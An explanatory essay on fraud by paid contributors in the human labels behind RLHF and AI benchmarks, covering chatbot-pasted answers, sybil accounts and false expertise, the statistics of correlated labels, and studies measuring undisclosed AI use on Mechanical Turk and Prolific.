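# Fraud in the human labels behind RLHF and AI evaluations

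## How human judgments become training signals and test scores

Companies that build AI language models depend on human judgments to train and test them. People write example answers, choose between pairs of outputs, grade responses, and compile answer keys for tests. Developers treat these judgments as ground truth, the standard against which they train or score a model. Paid contributors do much of this work, and developers reach them through data vendors such as Scale AI and Mercor, which recruit people and sell their labels.

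Label fraud occurs when a contributor misrepresents where a judgment came from. For example, a chatbot may have produced the judgment, one person may have submitted judgments under several names, or the contributor may lack a qualification that the task required. Reported cases go back at least to 2023. It is harder to establish how much such fraud changes trained models and published scores than whether it could change them. The effect depends partly on how labels are turned into training signals and test scores.

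### One label's path into a model

A contributor sees a prompt and two outputs, and marks one output as better. That mark is a preference label. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such labels to train a model towards outputs that people prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper's three steps are still the standard outline of RLHF.

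Contractors first supplied demonstrations of good behaviour for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a language model to imitate the demonstrations. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number predicting how highly people would rate the response. Finally, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

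Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for A, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the sum of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. Each label pushes the gap with a strength proportional to one minus the probability the model already assigned to that label. If the gap is 2 in A's favour, a label for A pushes it up with strength 0.12, and a label for B pushes it down with strength 0.88. The pushes cancel when 88% of the labels favour A, so the gap settles where the model's predicted probability for A matches A's share of the labels.

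Suppose 73% of honest raters prefer A, but false labels lower the recorded share to 60%. The fitted score gap shrinks from about 1.0 to 0.4, so training still favours A, but less strongly. Training favours the other response only if A's share falls below half. Real reward models generalise across thousands of comparisons instead of fitting each pair separately, so one stray label has little effect. But labels that all favour the same feature, such as length or a confident tone, have a cumulative effect, which is why copied labels can do more harm than random ones.

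### Where people enter the scoring

A benchmark with fixed questions needs an answer key, the set of answers it counts as correct. People write the key, and others usually check it in some way. Grading can then be automatic. A wrong entry penalises every model that answers correctly and rewards any model that makes the same mistake. If a contributor took the wrong answer from a chatbot, models related to that chatbot could benefit.

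Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so raters grade responses against written criteria. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project, raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary that made any claim not found in the original post, however small, could score no higher than 5 for accuracy. Researchers also use human ratings to check automated graders. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 workers from the online research platform Prolific rate 900 chatbot responses to test whether a language model judge gave similar scores.

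The same workforce often supplies both the training labels and the test ratings. Ouyang and colleagues' main result, that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, came from the labelling team that had also produced its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), one of the first applications of RLHF to text, warns that success with the same raters shows that the model has fitted those raters, including their quirks, but not whether their ratings capture what the developer cares about. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group that had produced no training data, and its preferences were similar. But this group came from the same vendors, so the check could have missed a fault common to a vendor's whole workforce.

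Public leaderboards collect votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example, a visitor compares two anonymous answers and picks one, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking. Voters need no qualifications, so the ranking depends heavily on how many different people cast the votes.

Rankings can shift without any cheating. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the labels that crowdworkers and screened experts gave to the same items in MultiPref, a public preference dataset covering six models. Where each pool was unanimous, the two pools still chose opposite winners on 9.2% of items. Swapping one pool for the other moved a model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points (one standard deviation), but the order of the six models did not change. Jha calculates that the same shift would change the rank of at least one model on a ten-model leaderboard with probability 0.86. That figure extrapolates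 from six models and assumes independent, roughly Gaussian shifts, so I would treat it as approximate. For comparison, fraud that moved win rates by two points would have no more effect than the choice between crowdworkers and experts.

A human baseline is the score that people reach on a benchmark, and developers cite it when they say that a model has matched or passed human performance. Participants who consult a chatbot distort this comparison. If participants would average 60% on their own, but a fifth of them paste in answers from a model that scores 90%, the measured baseline becomes 66%.

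### Who does the work, and what the pay rewards

The developer writes the guidelines and buys the labels from a vendor, which finds, tests and pays the contributors. Reviewers, some of them promoted contributors, check the work before delivery. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, the vendor put every annotation through at least two human reviews and removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with the others.

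*AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes this chain from the contributors' side, based on interviews with more than two dozen of them. Scale AI recruited through a site called Remotasks, and neither company's website mentioned the other. Buyers demanded strict confidentiality, and most contributors did not know whose model they were training. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but it also makes the developer rely on the vendor to find out who did the work.

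That dependence grows with scale. OpenAI could run a shared chat room with the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, supplied by Scale AI and the translation company Translated, for about 40,000 comparisons. It kept three labels per comparison, an average of roughly 19 per annotator, which is little evidence for judging any one person's work.

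According to Dzieza's industry sources, a basic preference label sold for about $1 in 2023, while an expert's rating could cost $50 or more. Remotasks contributors generally earned $10 to $25 an hour in the United States and $1 to $3 in Kenya. These gaps make it profitable for workers to falsely claim expertise or a different location. The market has since moved towards more expensive labels. bianet, a Turkish news site, put Mercor's annualised gross revenue at roughly $2 billion by June 2026.

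Paying by the piece rewards speed. Most Remotasks work was paid that way, as was the student annotation for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, whereas the OpenAI summarisation team paid by the hour. Time limits also encourage workers to rush. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that more than half of those with a time allowance per task thought it often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. One contractor told bianet that her client had slashed the time per task and that work that overran went unpaid.

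Quality checks also reward conformity. The summarisation team kept only labellers who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers. A contributor can use a chatbot to meet both. This is not evidence of how many people do so, but the checks were designed to catch slow, erratic or eccentric work, and AI-written answers usually have none of these faults.

### How noisy honest labels are

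Agreement, the rate at which independent raters give the same label, is the usual sign of quality, but it is modest even in careful projects. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, calls its own figure poor. At the upper end, human annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly four in five of 300 sampled pairs. Agreement also depends on the question. Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed more when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they gave one overall verdict. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their own comparisons after three days, about a third of the choices changed.

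| Work | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall verdict | 61.65% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness / safety separately | 69.00% / 66.53% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Same person, three days apart (75 comparisons) | 68.0% |
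| *RMB* | Students, helpfulness / harmlessness | 70% / 86% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labellers / a separate group | 72.6% / 77.3% |
| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | close to 80% |

These tasks differ, so the ranking means little, but 60% to 80% agreement is a fair expectation for ordinary preference work. Agreement is lower when annotators have more options to choose from. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three annotators chose the same one of four options 39% of the time, compared with the 6% expected from random guessing.

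If every comparison has a right answer and raters err independently, each with the same accuracy p, then two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 72% agreement implies that each is right about 83% of the time. Taking the majority of three labels should then raise agreement with an equally accurate researcher from 72% to about 78%. The summarisation team observed a rise to 77%. The match may be partly luck, since some comparisons are much harder than others, but it is what one would expect if honest errors are largely independent. The same team found that dropping the workers with the poorest agreement did not improve its reward model, so ordinary noise of this kind seems to do little harm.

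Published figures can also overstate how much annotators agreed. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, but only after keeping the three most similar labels for each comparison and discarding comparisons where even those three differed widely. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.268 and 0.389 for unfiltered labels from two other datasets. The difference in data explains some of that gap, but surely not all of it.

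High agreement among raters doesn't prove that humans did the rating. In the HumanAgencyBench study, OpenAI's o3 model matched the average human score better than individual workers matched the average of their peers (0.583 against 0.320 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement). A worker who had secretly submitted o3's ratings would probably have looked unusually reliable.

### Three kinds of fraud, and what falls outside them

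Wang and colleagues' rules for HelpSteer3-Preference are an example of what a buyer of human labels expects. They required three to five independent annotators per comparison, and allowed web searches but barred language-model tools. They asked for a relevant degree for science tasks, software-engineering experience for coding tasks and fluency in the language for multilingual tasks. Each type of fraud breaks one of these conditions, though there is no suggestion that contributors to this dataset did so.

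An AI-assisted submission is work that a contributor presents as their own judgment when a model produced some or all of it, against the task's rules. A sybil operator is a person or group that controls several accounts the platform counts as separate people. False expertise is a claim to a degree, profession, language or skill that the contributor lacks. These categories overlap. One Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that he ran accounts in several countries and had ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers.

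Fraud concerns where a label came from. Counting errors does not measure it, because a pasted answer can be correct and honest annotators make mistakes.

Honest error, where a rater reads both answers but misses a false statement in one, is the easiest case to distinguish. Real disagreement is more common. Zhang and colleagues found that raters took opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In the samples they read, more than three quarters of the disagreements stemmed from matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Factual or similar errors contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

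Some raters have no view to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the survey-research term "non-attitude" for an answer that someone gives only because the form requires one. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters in their data reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This could happen without any cheating, so an auditor who removes suspicious accounts and sees the results change has not yet shown that the accounts were fraudulent.

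Carelessness, such as clicking without reading, breaches the contributor's duty but involves no chatbot, false name or invented degree. In practice, it is hard to distinguish from fraud. The Memory-Aware paper excluded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete responses, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour, any of which could have come from carelessness or fraud. A saboteur wants to change the model or the ranking, while the typical fraudster wants the fee. Both can use the same methods. For example, someone who rigs a leaderboard through twenty accounts is both a saboteur and a sybil operator.

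AI help is not fraud when it is permitted. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is designed to combine human and model labelling. Annotators for RMB worked from lists of key features, some of which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had written. Such labels may still share a model's blind spots, but the buyer knows about the risk.

### Hard cases

A non-native speaker might run two English answers through a translation tool and then pick one herself. If the task neither required fluent English nor barred the tool, she has done nothing wrong. If she falsely claimed fluency to get onto the project, this is false expertise, even if her choices are sincere. If she instead chooses unaided but breaks the rules by having a chatbot write the required justification, the justification is an AI-assisted submission but the preference label is not. A dataset that records the two as one item will be partly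 wrong whether or not it marks that item as AI-assisted.

When a family shares one account, the platform sees one person where there are several, which is the reverse of a sybil operation. Sharing may well breach the terms of service, but it mainly damages quality records, because the son can work under a test result that his mother earned. If the task requires a degree that only she holds, his labels are a case of false expertise. Two relatives who have separate accounts and do their own work over the same internet connection have committed no fraud, though an automated check may classify them as one operator.

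A qualified doctor who asks a chatbot and agrees with its answer is a harder case. If the rules bar AI tools and she saw the chatbot's answer before forming a view, the definition of fraud covers her, even if the answer is right and she would have reached it alone. Nobody else can observe which came first, and the doctor herself may not know. If she settled on her answer first and changed nothing after checking it, she still broke the rule, but the judgment was her own. If the rules allow her to consult a chatbot, neither case is fraud. The statistical problem remains, because three doctors who each defer to the same chatbot have supplied something closer to one opinion than to three. If the developer then uses their labels to grade that chatbot, the chatbot is partly grading itself.

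## What copied and coordinated labels do to the arithmetic

Any single label may be wrong, so developers often buy several for the same item and take the majority. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which adding voters makes the majority more reliable if each voter is right more often than wrong and all vote independently. Raters are independent if, once you know the right answer, learning that one of them made a mistake doesn't change the chance that another did. Three doctors who defer to the same chatbot aren't independent, and neither are three accounts with one owner.

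The examples in this section use invented accuracies and fraud rates to show how much damage copied and coordinated labels could do, so the results are not measurements of any real dataset.

### One operator among five raters

Suppose five raters answer two-choice questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

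P(majority right) = 0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) = 0.942

If one operator controls three of the five accounts and gives the same answer on all of them, those three votes always form a majority. The two honest raters then never affect the outcome, and accuracy falls from 94.2% to the operator's own 80%. If the operator controls only two of the five accounts, accuracy falls to 89.6%, the same as with three independent raters.

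If the operator pastes answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each copied label is more likely to be right than the honest label it replaced, but the majority's accuracy still falls from 94.2% to 90%. Copying would improve the result only if the chatbot were right more than 94.2% of the time. That is possible on tasks where models outperform contributors, although copying creates a different problem when the labels go into an answer key.

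Three accounts that click at random do less harm if they click independently. With two honest raters alongside them, the majority is right 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% if all three repeat the same random click. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (2020) makes the general point that bad workers who act independently are simply low-skill workers, and that they do more damage the more they depend on each other.

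If an operator holds 10% of a large pool and the platform assigns accounts at random, the operator will control three or more of the five accounts on an item less than 1% of the time, and overall accuracy will fall only to 93.8%. At 30% of the pool, the operator has that majority, and so decides the label, on about 16% of items, and accuracy falls to 90.5%. The operator's accounts could end up on the same item more often if workers can choose their own tasks.

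Copied labels also raise agreement. Two independent raters with 80% accuracy give the same label 68% of the time. Five accounts make ten pairs, and if one operator submits the same label from three accounts, three of those pairs always agree. This raises average agreement to 77.6%. Unanimous items rise from 33% to 52% of the total, and the error rate on those items rises from 0.1% to 1.5%. A buyer who looked only at agreement would conclude that quality had improved, and 77.6% would be well within the usual range for honest preference work.

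Assuming that honest raters err independently makes fraud look worse than it probably is, because some questions mislead almost everyone. If raters are right 95% of the time on half the items and 65% on the other half, they still average 80%, but the majority vote of five honest raters is right only 88.2% of the time. The operator with three accounts then lowers the majority's accuracy by about 8 percentage points instead of 14.

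### How many people forty accounts are worth

The effective sample size converts a group of correlated raters into an equivalent number of independent ones. Survey statisticians use it for samples in which people resemble their neighbours. For n raters whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), it is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula for effective sample size comes from the variance of an average. If each label has variance σ², the average of n independent labels has variance σ²/n. If the labels tend to err together, with correlation ρ between each pair, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is the number of independent labels that would give the same variance.

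Forty accounts whose labels correlate at 0.5 have an effective sample size (n_eff) of 40/20.5, or about two independent people. If 24 of the 40 prefer response A, the standard error on that 60% share is about 8 percentage points if the labels are treated as independent, but about 35 after correcting for the correlation. Adding more accounts with the same correlation barely helps, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

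| Average correlation | 5 accounts | 40 accounts | 400 accounts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 40 | 400 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar conclusion about information sources in general and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". The ceiling depends on the correlation staying constant as the group grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters shrinks as their number rises. As a platform grows, an operator's influence shrinks if they stay at twelve accounts, but not if they keep 30% of all accounts.

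Suppose each contributor pastes the same chatbot's answer on a share q of tasks, chosen at random, and otherwise judges independently with the same accuracy. Two contributors share a source of error only when both paste, so the correlation between their errors is ρ = q². A correlation of 0.5 therefore requires everyone to paste on about 71% of tasks. But pasting on 30% of tasks, which gives ρ = 0.09, is enough to reduce forty contributors to the equivalent of about nine independent ones.

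In practice, contributors would use different chatbots, but measurements on panels of models suggest that this restores little independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, using pairs that had each been labeled by 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Errors were almost as correlated between models from different developers (0.39) as between models from the same developer (0.44).

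Other panels gave comparable results. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 model configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, with a wider gap between same-family and cross-family pairs (0.53 against 0.34). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth 3.5 votes. On one benchmark, errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56, though each model was right more than 90% of the time. So better chatbots would give contributors fewer wrong answers to paste, but the remaining errors might overlap more.

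These studies measured models, so their correlations aren't estimates for a human workforce in which some people cheat. Honest annotators' labels aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same kinds of question are equivalent to between four and six independent ones, assuming for simplicity that annotators are interchangeable.

Ignoring the correlation can change a reported result as well as its error bars. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs from one benchmark category and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they counted each pair as one observation.

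The effective sample size describes averages and can mislead about majorities. In the five-account example, three of the ten pairs are perfectly correlated and the rest are uncorrelated, so ρ is 0.3 and n_eff is 2.3. Yet the majority is only as accurate as one rater, because the three matching votes always decide the winner, even though the two honest votes move the average. Hossain and colleagues give the same warning and built a case in which a subgroup of judges failed together. As they increased the contamination, measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent while its majority decisions got worse. A low average correlation is therefore weak evidence that no group of accounts is acting together.

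### Random and copied errors in an answer key

Suppose two models take a two-choice test. Model X is truly right on 80% of items and model Y on 84%, and their errors are independent.

If coin tosses replace 30% of the key, each model matches the tosses half the time:

- X scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%.
- Y scores 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 73.8%.

The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.8, but Y stays ahead. Chance can still reverse the order on a short test. With 1,000 questions, Y would score higher about 99% of the time under a clean key and about 95% under the random one. Roughly doubling the number of questions would bring the 95% back up to about 99%.

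Now suppose contributors copied that 30% of the key from X. X matches every copied entry, right or wrong. Y matches a copied entry when both models are right (0.80 × 0.84) or both are wrong (0.20 × 0.16), which together comes to 70.4%:

- X scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 1 = 86%.
- Y scores 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.704 = 79.9%.

| Answer key | Share of key that is wrong | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 0% | 80% | 84% |
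| 30% random | 15% | 71% | 73.8% |
| 30% copied from X | 6% | 86% | 79.9% |

The copied key contains fewer than half as many errors as the random one, but only the copied key puts the models in the wrong order. An auditor who checked only the share of wrong entries would rate the copied key as better. Adding questions wouldn't correct the ranking, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong one.

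A close contest can be reversed when much less than 30% of the key comes from X. These models tie at 12%, when only 2.4% of the key is wrong. If Y's true lead were one point, about 3% would be enough, while erasing a ten-point lead would take about 28%. Fraud on this scale therefore threatens the order of near-equal models much more than a claim that one model is far better than another.

Setting the answer key by majority vote doesn't remove the problem. In this example, each question gets five labels from the earlier pool of 80%-accurate raters, and the operator's accounts paste answers from X. With no fraud, X scores 76.5% and Y 80.1% against a key that contains some errors, because the honest majority is sometimes wrong. When the operator holds 10% of the accounts, Y leads by only half a point. At 30%, X scores 86.0% and Y 77.5%, even though the key is still 90.5% accurate.

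The result also depends on how closely Y resembles X. If Y were wrong on half of the items that X gets wrong, it would match 84% of the copied entries and score 84% overall, still behind X but no longer penalised. An unrelated model of the same quality would score about four points lower. Which models gain from copied labels therefore depends on which chatbots the contributors used. Kohli avoided a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, because its official answers in some categories come from models, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude, and using it to test judges from the same families would have been circular. That use of models is publicly known, but researchers would not know which benchmarks to avoid if contributors had copied labels secretly.

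These figures are for the worst case, in which the fraudulent entries come from a model under test. Answers copied from an old or unrelated model would not particularly favour X or Y. Controlled experiments have measured how much AI-assisted labels inflate real scores, and others have tested what flipped labels do to a reward model.

### When agreement decides which raters to trust

A buyer could respond by trusting some raters more than others. Without an answer key, the obvious evidence of skill is agreement with other raters. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013), for instance, identifies skilled workers "essentially by their tendency to agree with each other". *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) shows through simulations and analysis that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate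 if their estimates are independent and unbiased.

The classic method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which deals with patient records where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true entries. The method can start with the majority vote as a first guess at the answers. It estimates each rater's error rate by comparing their labels with that guess, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who appear more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

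*Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) sets out the simplest version, in which each rater has one fixed accuracy p and raters are independent given the true answer. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a rater's vote has weight log(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 1.39 for a rater who is right 80% of the time and 0 for one who is right half the time. The method therefore deals well with raters who click at random independently of each other, because it estimates their accuracy at about half and gives their votes almost no weight.

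It can do the reverse with a coordinated group. Return to five accounts that are each right 80% of the time, with one operator behind just two of them. Given plenty of items, the steps go as follows:

1. The majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The operator's accounts match it on 89% of items and each honest rater matches it on 79%, because the paired accounts help to create the majority that the method then uses to judge them.
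2. These figures give each of the operator's accounts a weight of 2.10 and each honest rater a weight of 1.32. The pair now outweighs all three honest raters together (4.21 against 3.95).
3. The estimated answers shift further towards the pair in every later round. Eventually the method rates the operator's accounts as 100% accurate and the honest raters as 68% accurate, although all five are right equally often.

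The final answers are the operator's, which are 80% accurate. Plain majority voting would have been 89.6% accurate. If the platform used the estimates to decide whom to pay or keep, it would drop the honest raters first.

The error comes from assuming that raters make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, two raters who always agree must both be nearly perfect, since independent mistakes would sometimes give them different answers. A common source would explain the agreement equally well, but the model doesn't allow for one. The same problem arises in medicine. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how dependent errors distort estimates of test accuracy when no definitive test exists.

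It is less clear how often this happens outside constructed examples. On Kohli's panel of correlated models, the Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). In a simulation for *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), a weighted majority vote did worse than an unweighted one once saboteurs made up about 30% of the workers, while two probabilistic methods held up until about 35%. But those workers were trying to spoil the labels, whereas a fraudster who wants the fee has good reason to submit answers that are usually right.

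Platforms can mix gold questions, which have known answers, in with ordinary tasks to give the method a reference point outside the group. In the five-account example, they would show that every account is right 80% of the time, and the weights would become equal again. They would not expose the operator, whose accounts are as accurate as anyone else's. Finding the link requires evidence about how the accounts relate to each other. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses response patterns to identify cooperating adversaries, and *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring rules that give no credit for agreement a chatbot could have produced.

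### The sybil problem

Five labels count as five opinions only if five people gave them, but a platform can see only the accounts that submitted them. Computer scientists met this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where participants' machines share work without a central server. These networks give the same job to several machines so that one faulty machine cannot spoil the result. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur pointed out that this protection fails if one machine can pose as many. He argued that, without a trusted central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

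Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual participant, from an identity, which is all that others can observe. Without an authority, two identities can prove that they belong to different entities only by doing something that a single entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But the puzzles must be easy enough for the least capable honest participant, so an entity with ten times that participant's resources can pass as ten. If the tests happen at different times, one entity can take them in turn and create as many identities as it likes. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this, because a large enough group of false identities can vouch for an unlimited number of others.

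Labelling platforms have rough equivalents of these tests. If applicants can take an entrance exam whenever they like, one person can take it repeatedly under different names. Referrals let accepted accounts bring in others. The effort of producing passable work used to limit how many accounts one person could keep active. A chatbot raises that limit considerably, so someone using one is much like the participant with ten times the resources.

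Data vendors still have a defense under Douceur's result, because a vendor is a central authority and can demand identity documents. That defense depends on how well the vendor ties each account to one person, and on whether the tie still holds after sign-up, since the owner can hand the account to someone else. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the research, calls sybil workers a common category of fraud, though that is not a measured rate.

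Even perfect identity checks would only partly solve the independence problem, because verified people can still paste answers from the same chatbot. If forty of them each do so on 71% of their tasks, their labels provide about as much information as labels from two people working honestly.

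## Measurements of undisclosed AI use by crowd workers

The damage done by copied labels depends on how often contributors paste in a chatbot's answer. Researchers have measured this mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two open platforms where people do short paid tasks and surveys. Most of the studies count any use of AI, whether or not the task forbade it, so their figures are not rates of fraud. Estimates range from 1% to over 80%, depending on the platform, the task and whether the researchers counted people or pieces of work.

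### The 2023 study on Mechanical Turk

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives an early and much-cited estimate, dating from about 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The team, from the Swiss university EPFL, reran a task from a 2019 experiment in which workers had condensed abstracts from a medical journal, so it already had summaries that predated ChatGPT. On Mechanical Turk, 44 workers wrote new summaries of about 100 words for $1 each, and 46 summaries remained after the team removed duplicates. The instructions did not mention AI, so workers who used ChatGPT broke no stated rule.

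The team trained a classifier to distinguish the older human summaries from 320 summaries the team had generated by giving ChatGPT the task's instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of test examples, or 97% when the abstracts were new to it. It then estimated the probability that each of the 46 new summaries was AI-written. Of these, 21 (46%) scored above 50%, and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. The published range of 33% to 46% comes from these two cut-offs on one classifier. The statistical uncertainty is wider, with 95% intervals of 20% to 45% for the lower figure and 31% to 61% for the higher.

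The keystroke records were used only to check the classifier's results afterwards, although the paper describes its estimate as a combination of the two. The classifier labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human. All 15 summaries above the stricter cut-off involved pasting. The team also looked for text pasted from somewhere other than the abstract. In 13 of the pasted summaries, the longest passage shared with the abstract was under a tenth of the abstract's length, and the classifier had labelled ten of those as AI-written.

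Both signals can be wrong. The classifier was trained on ChatGPT's output from one prompt, so it could miss text that was heavily edited or came from another chatbot, and it could flag a person who happens to write like ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged none of the five typed summaries, but that is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 45%. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, since workers pasted text in 41 of the 46 summaries and 26 of those looked human, often because they reused phrases from the abstract. If a worker retyped ChatGPT's answer, the keystroke check would wrongly count the summary as human. The two signals still agree well enough to show that AI use was common on this task, but 44 workers on one task are too few to estimate a rate for the platform.

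### The follow-up on Prolific

A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, ran the same task on Prolific, with two Prolific employees on the team. The preprint reports 168 workers and the published version of 2025 reports 161, but the percentages are identical. Estimates of AI use ranged from 33% to 35% across three ways of counting the classifier's results. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries from workers who had pasted text and 9% from those who had not. If all of that 9% were false positives, the same error rate applied to everyone, and the classifier missed no AI use, actual use would still be about 27%.

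The team then tried to prevent AI use. It split 720 workers at random into nine groups, combining three kinds of request with three kinds of hurdle. The indirect request asked workers to use their own words, while the direct one told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI models. The classifier's estimates of AI use were:

| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
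| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request plus either hurdle cut AI use by a little over 40%. The bottom row is the closest these two studies come to measuring fraud, because those workers were explicitly told not to use AI. About one in four apparently used it anyway without a hurdle, and about one in six with one.

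The direct request reduced admitted AI use more than actual use. Without hurdles, admitted use fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate fell from 27.6% to 24.0%, which could be chance. Actual use may have fallen further than the estimate suggests, because some of the estimate may consist of false positives that no request could reduce. But some workers clearly hid their AI use. Of the 31 people who showed near-certain signs of it, such as impossibly fast completion or leftover text from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted it.

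The AI-written summaries kept 40% of the keywords that carried essential information, compared with 31% for human summaries, so a buyer who graded on that measure would have preferred them. They were also more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1% for human summaries. Similar wording would be expected if many workers were drawing on one source, but it doesn't prove that the summaries shared the same mistakes. Workers who received the direct request kept somewhat fewer keywords, so asking for human work lowered measured quality.

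Both studies date from mid-2023, when chatbots were new and much weaker. They are still a useful baseline, but more recent work on Prolific has found different results.

### What workers admit

Self-report is the cheapest way to measure AI use, but the results vary a lot with the question. For *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero asked Prolific participants about using AI to answer open-ended survey questions. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about two-thirds said they had never used it, a quarter used it sometimes and under 10% used it very frequently. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) surveyed German participants on Prolific in June 2026, and only 6% reported using AI to write responses or pick multiple-choice answers.

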